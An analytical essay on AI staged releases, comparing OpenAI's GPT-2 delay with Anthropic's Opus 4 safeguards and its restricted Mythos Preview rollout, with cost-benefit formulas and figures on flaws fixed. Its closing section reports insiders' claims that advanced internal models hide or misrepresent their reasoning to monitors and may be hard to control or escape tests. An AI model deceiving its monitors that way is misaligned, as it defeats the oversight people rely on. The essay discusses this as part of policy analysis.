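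AI companies issue warnings far less often than weather services do. Someone living in a tornado area may hear dozens of warnings and learn the next day whether each was correct. Nobody could check the warning about GPT-2 that quickly, and there have been few comparable cases. People therefore have less chance to get used to ignoring such warnings, but a single memorable case can shape how they judge the whole industry.

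The biggest difference between public forecasters and AI companies is their motive. A forecaster makes no money from a tornado warning, so people will probably attribute a false alarm to error. An AI company that calls its model dangerous also implies that the model is powerful, which may appeal to investors. When no harm follows, people can conclude that the company was advertising, which damages trust more than an honest mistake does. The tornado studies may therefore understate how much a company's false alarm weakens later warnings.

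A company can gain some credibility if its caution is expensive. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that withholding Mythos showed Anthropic took the risk seriously, because selling the model could bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Wiblin gave no source for that estimate and ignored the possibility that the model wasn't ready and Anthropic wanted excitement before going public. Anthropic was also not giving up all its sales. According to *Mythical monster*, it planned to cover the first $100 million of its partners' use and then charge them five times the price of its previous model. The argument fits GPT-2 better, since OpenAI was not selling it to anyone, but OpenAI also gave up less by withholding it.

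One company's false alarm can also hurt another. Critics used OpenAI's behavior in 2019 against Anthropic, partly because some of the same people were involved. Since OpenAI bears only part of this harm, it has too little reason to avoid causing it.

### How much lost trust would outweigh the benefits

The fourth premise requires a comparison. The earlier rule for withholding a model can include the loss of trust, T, as a further cost:

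p × s × L + N + K > C + T

T depends on three things: the chance q that a later warning will concern a real danger, the harm H that people could avoid if they all heeded it, and the fall d in the share who do so because of the earlier false alarm. Then

T = q × H × d

In the invented example used before, the norm is worth 0.3 and the practice 0.2. Let q be 5% and H be 200, ten times the harm at stake in the current model. If the false alarm reduces the share of people who heed the later warning by one percentage point, T is 0.1, and the norm and practice together still outweigh it. If the share falls by five points, T is 0.5, which cancels both. With a larger H, a smaller drop would cancel them.

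The objection is therefore serious even if the effect on each listener is slight. But nobody seems to have measured d for GPT-2, and the reaction to Mythos doesn't suggest that trust has collapsed. Researchers could estimate d with a survey experiment. They would tell half the participants the GPT-2 story, show everyone the same new warning about an AI model, and compare how many in each half support precautions. Until someone does this, critics can claim only that the loss of trust might have outweighed the delay's benefits.

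### Whether OpenAI was candid

A false alarm does more damage if people come to think the warning was insincere. OpenAI's staff acted partly for symbolic reasons, but the company's announcement emphasized misuse. A critic could fairly ask whether OpenAI exaggerated the danger to gain an audience for its views on publishing.

OpenAI did not hide the other purpose. Its announcement called the decision an experiment, and Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported in 2019 that the company said it was trying to establish a norm. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later praised OpenAI for explaining what it was withholding and listing its concerns. Someone who read the whole announcement in February 2019 would not have been surprised by the symbolic reasons.

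OpenAI was less clear about which danger it meant. It told reporters afterward that it did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe, and that it worried more about text generators in general. The announcement does refer to "large language models" when it explains the decision. But when a company expresses a general worry and withholds a particular model in the same sentence, most readers will think that model is the problem. The Next Web complained that OpenAI had combined a story about a new system with one about the ethics of releasing such systems.

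OpenAI also called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means keeping a flaw private until its maker has fixed it, so the phrase made a tentative decision sound like an established procedure for handling a proven danger. The EFF objected that fake news has no maker who could issue a fix, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

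OpenAI's use of the word "experiment" is good evidence that it did not intend to deceive anyone, because a company trying to cause alarm would hardly volunteer its doubts, but it is a poor defense of how OpenAI communicated. The doubts came near the end of a long post, while the press coverage spread a much simpler message. When a reader of Lipton's blog defended OpenAI by quoting the passage about the experiment, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. OpenAI briefed the journalists itself and could have told them plainly that it had no evidence of GPT-2 doing harm. The fairest verdict is that OpenAI was honest in writing but left a false impression that it could have done more to prevent.

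Whenever a laboratory withholds a model to set an example, staff who sincerely care about the norm will be tempted to let exaggerated headlines stand, because more people will hear about the example if the danger sounds more alarming.

### Stating the odds and the purpose

A laboratory could lose less trust by saying how likely it thinks the harm is. In the earlier example, the laboratory put the risk at 10% and a critic put it at 1%, and one harmless release lowered an observer's confidence in the laboratory only from 50% to 48%. If the observer had understood the laboratory to mean 90%, the same outcome would have lowered that confidence to about 9%. OpenAI gave no number, so each reader had to guess one, and the headlines encouraged a high guess.

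The salting experiment supports this advice. Showing the chance of freezing raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and led to better decisions. At the 20% threshold, it also made students more likely to follow the aid's advice, which a small reduction in false alarms had not done. Another set of experiments found that a firm instruction to take precautions is more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because it sounds more certain than it is, and that combining the instruction with a probability works well. However, the gain in trust in the salting experiment was small, and students had no reason to suspect a sales motive behind the aid's advice.

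A low number can also make people too relaxed. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who were shown a chance of freezing between about 17% and 23% salted less often than those shown only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. People may likewise ignore a laboratory that announces a 5% risk, so it should also say how bad the harm would be and why 5% is enough to justify waiting. It could add how much the model raises the risk compared with what is already available. Doctors sometimes present risks this way, but LeClerc warns that such comparisons can make people overcautious.

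A number from a company with a stake in the matter deserves little trust unless outsiders can examine the basis for it. OpenAI could have given a few academic researchers access to the large model when it briefed the press. The researchers might have confirmed OpenAI's concern or told reporters that the model was less alarming than it looked, and either would have made the coverage more accurate.

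OpenAI could also have emphasized its wish to set an example, for instance by saying that it was unsure about GPT-2 but wanted to test a procedure the field would need later. It may have feared that other researchers would ignore a precaution they knew was partly symbolic. Connor Leahy's case suggests otherwise, since a frank appeal to the norm persuaded him to withhold his copy. But he already took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and the same appeal might not have persuaded a newspaper reader or a rival company.

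## How the three standards apply when the danger has been measured

In 2019, OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-2 might be dangerous was the quality of its writing. By 2025, developers were testing models for specific dangerous abilities before releasing them. Two decisions by Anthropic show the difference such tests make. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 while the test results were still inconclusive. In April 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview after the model found serious flaws in widely used software.

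Tests measure what a model can do, not how many people would use it to cause harm or how well their targets would defend themselves, so even with good test results, a laboratory has to estimate part of the risk.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, requires stronger protections once a model reaches certain thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needs the protections Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it reaches this threshold, or if the company cannot yet show that it is well below it.

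Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it was releasing Opus 4 with these protections (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), although it had not determined that the model needed them.

Anthropic gave both a precautionary reason and a learning reason. As a precaution, it acted because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its announcement noted that its policy let it "err on the side of caution". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the learning reason, which is that the company expected to have to refine the protections and wanted to start early so that it would be ready before they were required.

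Anthropic first justified the protections as a way to learn. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided that its next top model would get them even if it had not established that they were necessary. This is the clearest example in the cases so far of caution justified as practice, and Anthropic gave that reason before anyone could know how Opus 4 would turn out. OpenAI didn't describe GPT-2 as practice for AGI until six years after its release.

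The precaution also had only small drawbacks, because Anthropic still released the model. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Users lost some harmless answers that the classifiers blocked by mistake, and Anthropic paid for extra computing. The earlier threshold for withholding a model, C ÷ (s × L), also applies to a safeguard. If C is only 0.1, L is 20 and the safeguard prevents half the harm, the threshold is 1%. A company that cannot rule out a serious danger can easily put the risk above 1%.

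OpenAI did not have this option in 2019, because anyone who downloaded the weights could have removed a filter. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy such a large file.

Anthropic's provisional wording left room for criticism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept that commitment, since it had not found that Opus 4 definitely crossed the threshold. A company that acts before the evidence is complete can get credit for caution while avoiding any duties a definite finding would bring.

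### Mythos Preview and the selected defenders

Anthropic had much stronger evidence about Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

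Outside tests supported the general claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.7.

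Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. These organizations were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also paid for much of this early use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

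On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, only to selected users. Access to its successor still requires vetting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but not the ones that had worried Anthropic.

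On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. Eighteen days later, it judged its own to be good enough. It had been working on them for months, and outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around them without finding a method that worked generally. But the UK institute made progress toward one in a brief test, so Anthropic's new judgment may reflect a greater willingness to release as well as better safeguards.

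### How many flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic said in its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Outsiders cannot count most of the partners' fixes, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it.

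Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November, which also include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
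| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which a project has released a repair. The larger number better measures what defenders did, although it does not show how many users installed the repairs. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

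Even 629 is a small share, mainly because checking and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws and found only one real flaw, a minor one. AI can't yet be trusted to do all the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 write repairs for six serious flaws, and found that few of the repairs blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking something else.

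More than four-fifths of the known open-source fixes came after 22 May, and Fable 5 was on sale by 9 June. For this kind of software, the restricted period gave defenders time to find flaws but not to fix most of them. Later fixes still protect people, provided Fable 5's safeguards stop attackers from using it to find the same flaws. Users also have to install the fixes quickly, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public.

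VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would probably also be rare if defenders had found the flaws first. As with GPT-2, the absence of harm is weak evidence for either side.

### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that the UK institute had found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already use it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it also became the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defenders.

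This helps explain why the security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, dismissed the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The test results suggest that it was better than most models when Anthropic announced it, but no longer stood out by the time he wrote, after the May report.

Anthropic kept a comparable model from the public for about three weeks, counting from the announcement, or for two to three months if it could have released one in February, when it first had such models. Both periods are much shorter than the six months before the Brown students matched GPT-2. But laboratory test scores do not show how much help a stranger could get. OpenAI gave vetted security workers different guardrails through a separate program, which suggests that ordinary users faced more limits. Attackers may have waited longer than the test scores imply.

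The restriction on Mythos Preview also gave the most important defenders the model first, which OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 hardly did. Much of the defensive work that counted as a loss for GPT-2 therefore became a benefit, and the harm-prevention case is much stronger here, even though the head start was shorter. Defenders repaired hundreds of flaws that attackers could otherwise have found, whereas the GPT-2 partners mostly produced research about what might happen.

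### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that such decisions also improve how other companies behave. On 21 October 2026, he replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's response to a backlash over an AI safety bill. Amodei called Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top" (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). He wrote that Anthropic could "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, but only if it is among the leaders.

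He listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. One was to withhold Mythos-class models from general release from February to June. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

If Amodei is right about how much Anthropic gave up by restricting its model, the restriction is better evidence of commitment than most of the 2019 decisions, in which developers gave up little. The UK test results make his claim plausible, since OpenAI was selling a comparable model while Anthropic's was restricted. But Amodei was defending his own company, and nobody can tell how much of its lead Anthropic would have kept without the restriction. Selling a model quickly also helps rivals, who can study what it does.

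A costly decision shows that Anthropic was willing to act on the norm. It does not show that anyone followed. The obvious place to look is OpenAI, which offered a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders through a program called Daybreak. Axios describes OpenAI's way of releasing models with strong hacking skills as similar to Anthropic's. There are three plausible explanations for the similarity:

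- OpenAI followed Anthropic's example.
- OpenAI saw in its own tests that such a model was dangerous, and would have restricted it anyway.
- The government asked for restrictions.

The best evidence for the third explanation comes from a later model, GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI initially limited at the government's request. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, the second explanation is enough, because a company can see the risk of selling a hacking tool to strangers without a competitor's example. Anthropic's example may have made the choice easier, but there is no public record of OpenAI giving it as a reason. OpenAI also made the standard GPT-5.5 generally available while Anthropic was still withholding a model with similar test scores. OpenAI's releases were therefore consistent with a norm of giving defenders special access, but not with a norm of withholding any model this capable.

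Anthropic has a better claim to have influenced the companies that joined Glasswing. It invited others in the industry to help set standards and suggested that an independent body eventually take over the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the project had grown from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 by June. But joining gave these organizations a powerful tool for protecting their own software, so it was in their interest whether or not they accepted any duty about how to release AI models.

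### The government steps in

In June 2026 the US government made it much harder to tell which decisions were voluntary. An executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and reported in October that one analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

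Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after deciding that its safeguards were good enough. Three days later, the government overruled that decision, and the models were withdrawn until 1 July. The 19-day withdrawal may have prevented some harm, but it cannot count toward a norm of voluntary caution, because Anthropic had already chosen to release the models.

The same problem affects any limited release after 12 June. A company that holds a model back might be following a norm, obeying an undisclosed government request, or avoiding losses like those Anthropic suffered when it had to withdraw a product from customers, and outsiders could not tell which. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so researchers cannot check what the government asked for.

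Decisions made before June are easier to credit as voluntary, though even these were not entirely independent. Anthropic said in its April announcement that it was already discussing Mythos Preview's abilities with US officials, but it did not say that they had asked for the restriction. The Opus 4 safeguards of 2025 are the clearer example of a voluntary decision.

Officials had an independent reason to act once a model could break into important software. A defender of the norm could still see government involvement as a sign of success, since Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms becoming part of institutions' rules, and the executive order asked for the kind of early outside access that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried. But crediting the companies' example would require evidence that officials had drawn on it, such as a rule copied from Glasswing.

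A government can also compel a developer who ignores everyone else's caution. The norm against releasing copies of GPT-2 was weak because it couldn't do this. But a government's power stops at its jurisdiction, and by October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### What Anthropic had practiced

Anthropic did not mention GPT-2 when it announced the Opus 4 safeguards, Project Glasswing or Fable 5. The known link to 2019 is people such as Amodei and Jack Clark, who had worked on both. That is too little to show the GPT-2 delay helped with Mythos.

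In June Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers as "an extension of this previous work", meaning the classifiers it had been running on earlier models. Opus 4's classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5's also covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. For Opus 4, Anthropic had also created exemptions for vetted users and had paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It did both again in 2026.

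Anthropic planned a second rehearsal in April 2026. It said it would introduce its new hacking safeguards with an Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview, and refine them there. This was better practice than GPT-2 had provided, because the trial came shortly before the real need, as the Manchester exercises had, and because staff practiced with the tool they were going to use.

Anthropic would probably have needed longer to release Fable 5 if it had started building classifiers in April. Saving that time would meet the test for a useful rehearsal, though Anthropic has not published an estimate of it, and other developers built similar filters without making a public event of it. The practice had also prepared Anthropic to block dangerous requests, but not for the main difficulty in Glasswing, which was getting people outside the company to check and repair thousands of flaws.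 In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human review as the bottleneck, with about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws examined.

### The three cases compared

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing writing samples | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons | Thousands of serious flaws found, and outside hacking tests |
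| What the developer restricted | Weights of the larger models | Answers about biological weapons | The whole model, except for selected defenders |
| Length of the restriction | Almost nine months | No delay to release, and no fixed end to the safeguards | Nine weeks from the announcement to Fable 5 |
| Time until a rival had a similar model | About six months | Not relevant, since the model was on sale | About three weeks from the announcement |
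| Known benefit to defenders | Research by four partners | Protections tested in real use | Hundreds of flaws fixed, many after June |
| Influence on other developers | Some copied the delay, others defied it | Methods published, but little evidence of who used them | OpenAI made similar offers to defenders, for unclear reasons |
| Link to earlier practice | None known | Trial of the safeguards on Sonnet 3.7 | Classifiers developed from earlier ones |

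Norms and practice were much of the reason to withhold GPT-2 because the expected harm was small. They matter less to the decision to withhold a model when the harm is large. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 for norms and practice halved the threshold from 25% to 12.5%. Now suppose L is 400 instead of 20, waiting costs 4 instead of 1 because the model is worth a lot of money, and s stays at 0.2. The threshold is then 5%, and the same 0.5 lowers it only to about 4.4%. A laboratory that has watched its model break into software will usually put the risk above both figures, so it should restrict the model even if nobody follows its example and its staff learn nothing.

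Norms and practice still affect how well the restriction works. Anthropic could release Fable 5 in June partly because it had working classifiers, and Glasswing depended on dozens of organizations being willing to cooperate. Opus 4 lies between the other two cases. Its danger was uncertain, so the value of practice could still reasonably be the deciding factor.

### When no later stage may be safe

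Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies now doubt their newest models will ever reach the release that is supposed to conclude a staged release. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

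The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But neither company rejected the concern in its reply, as Mills reports it. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold models back even at a cost.

Waiting makes sense if a laboratory has a fair chance of solving the problem while it waits. If researchers have a 20% chance each month of finding an adequate safeguard, the average wait is five months. If the chance is 2%, the average wait is 50 months, by which time the model will be obsolete and the laboratory will probably have several stronger ones with the same problem. Setting a release date would only pressure staff to declare the model safe. The laboratory needs to say in advance what evidence would allow the next stage,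 and to accept that it may never get that evidence.

Early stages also have to produce evidence that people can trust. GPT-2 could not behave well on purpose while researchers were studying it. Some of Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a trial with a few partners could go well and reveal little about what the model would do later.

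OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access because they worried about what other people would do with a model, so choosing trustworthy users helped. This protection is weaker when the model itself may deceive its users or get out of a test environment, because a trustworthy bank or software company is then also at risk, and so is the laboratory.

Mills reports that some insiders favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products based on the models' work. This would keep the models from criminals, but internal use is already a stage of deployment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills writes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

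Keeping a model internal would also be a poor way to set a norm, since outsiders could not see what the company had withheld, why, or how it was using the model. A company could gain a large advantage in research while appearing cautious. Outside assessors with access to the model could check this, but they would need permission to publish their findings.

Some of the employees think companies should stop training new models. Short of that, a laboratory could require evidence of control before it trains a larger model, rather than before it releases one. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. A laboratory that did this alone would face the difficulty OpenAI had with GPT-2, because its competitors could keep going. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which would address that problem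 if the other developers accepted them and somebody could check that they complied.
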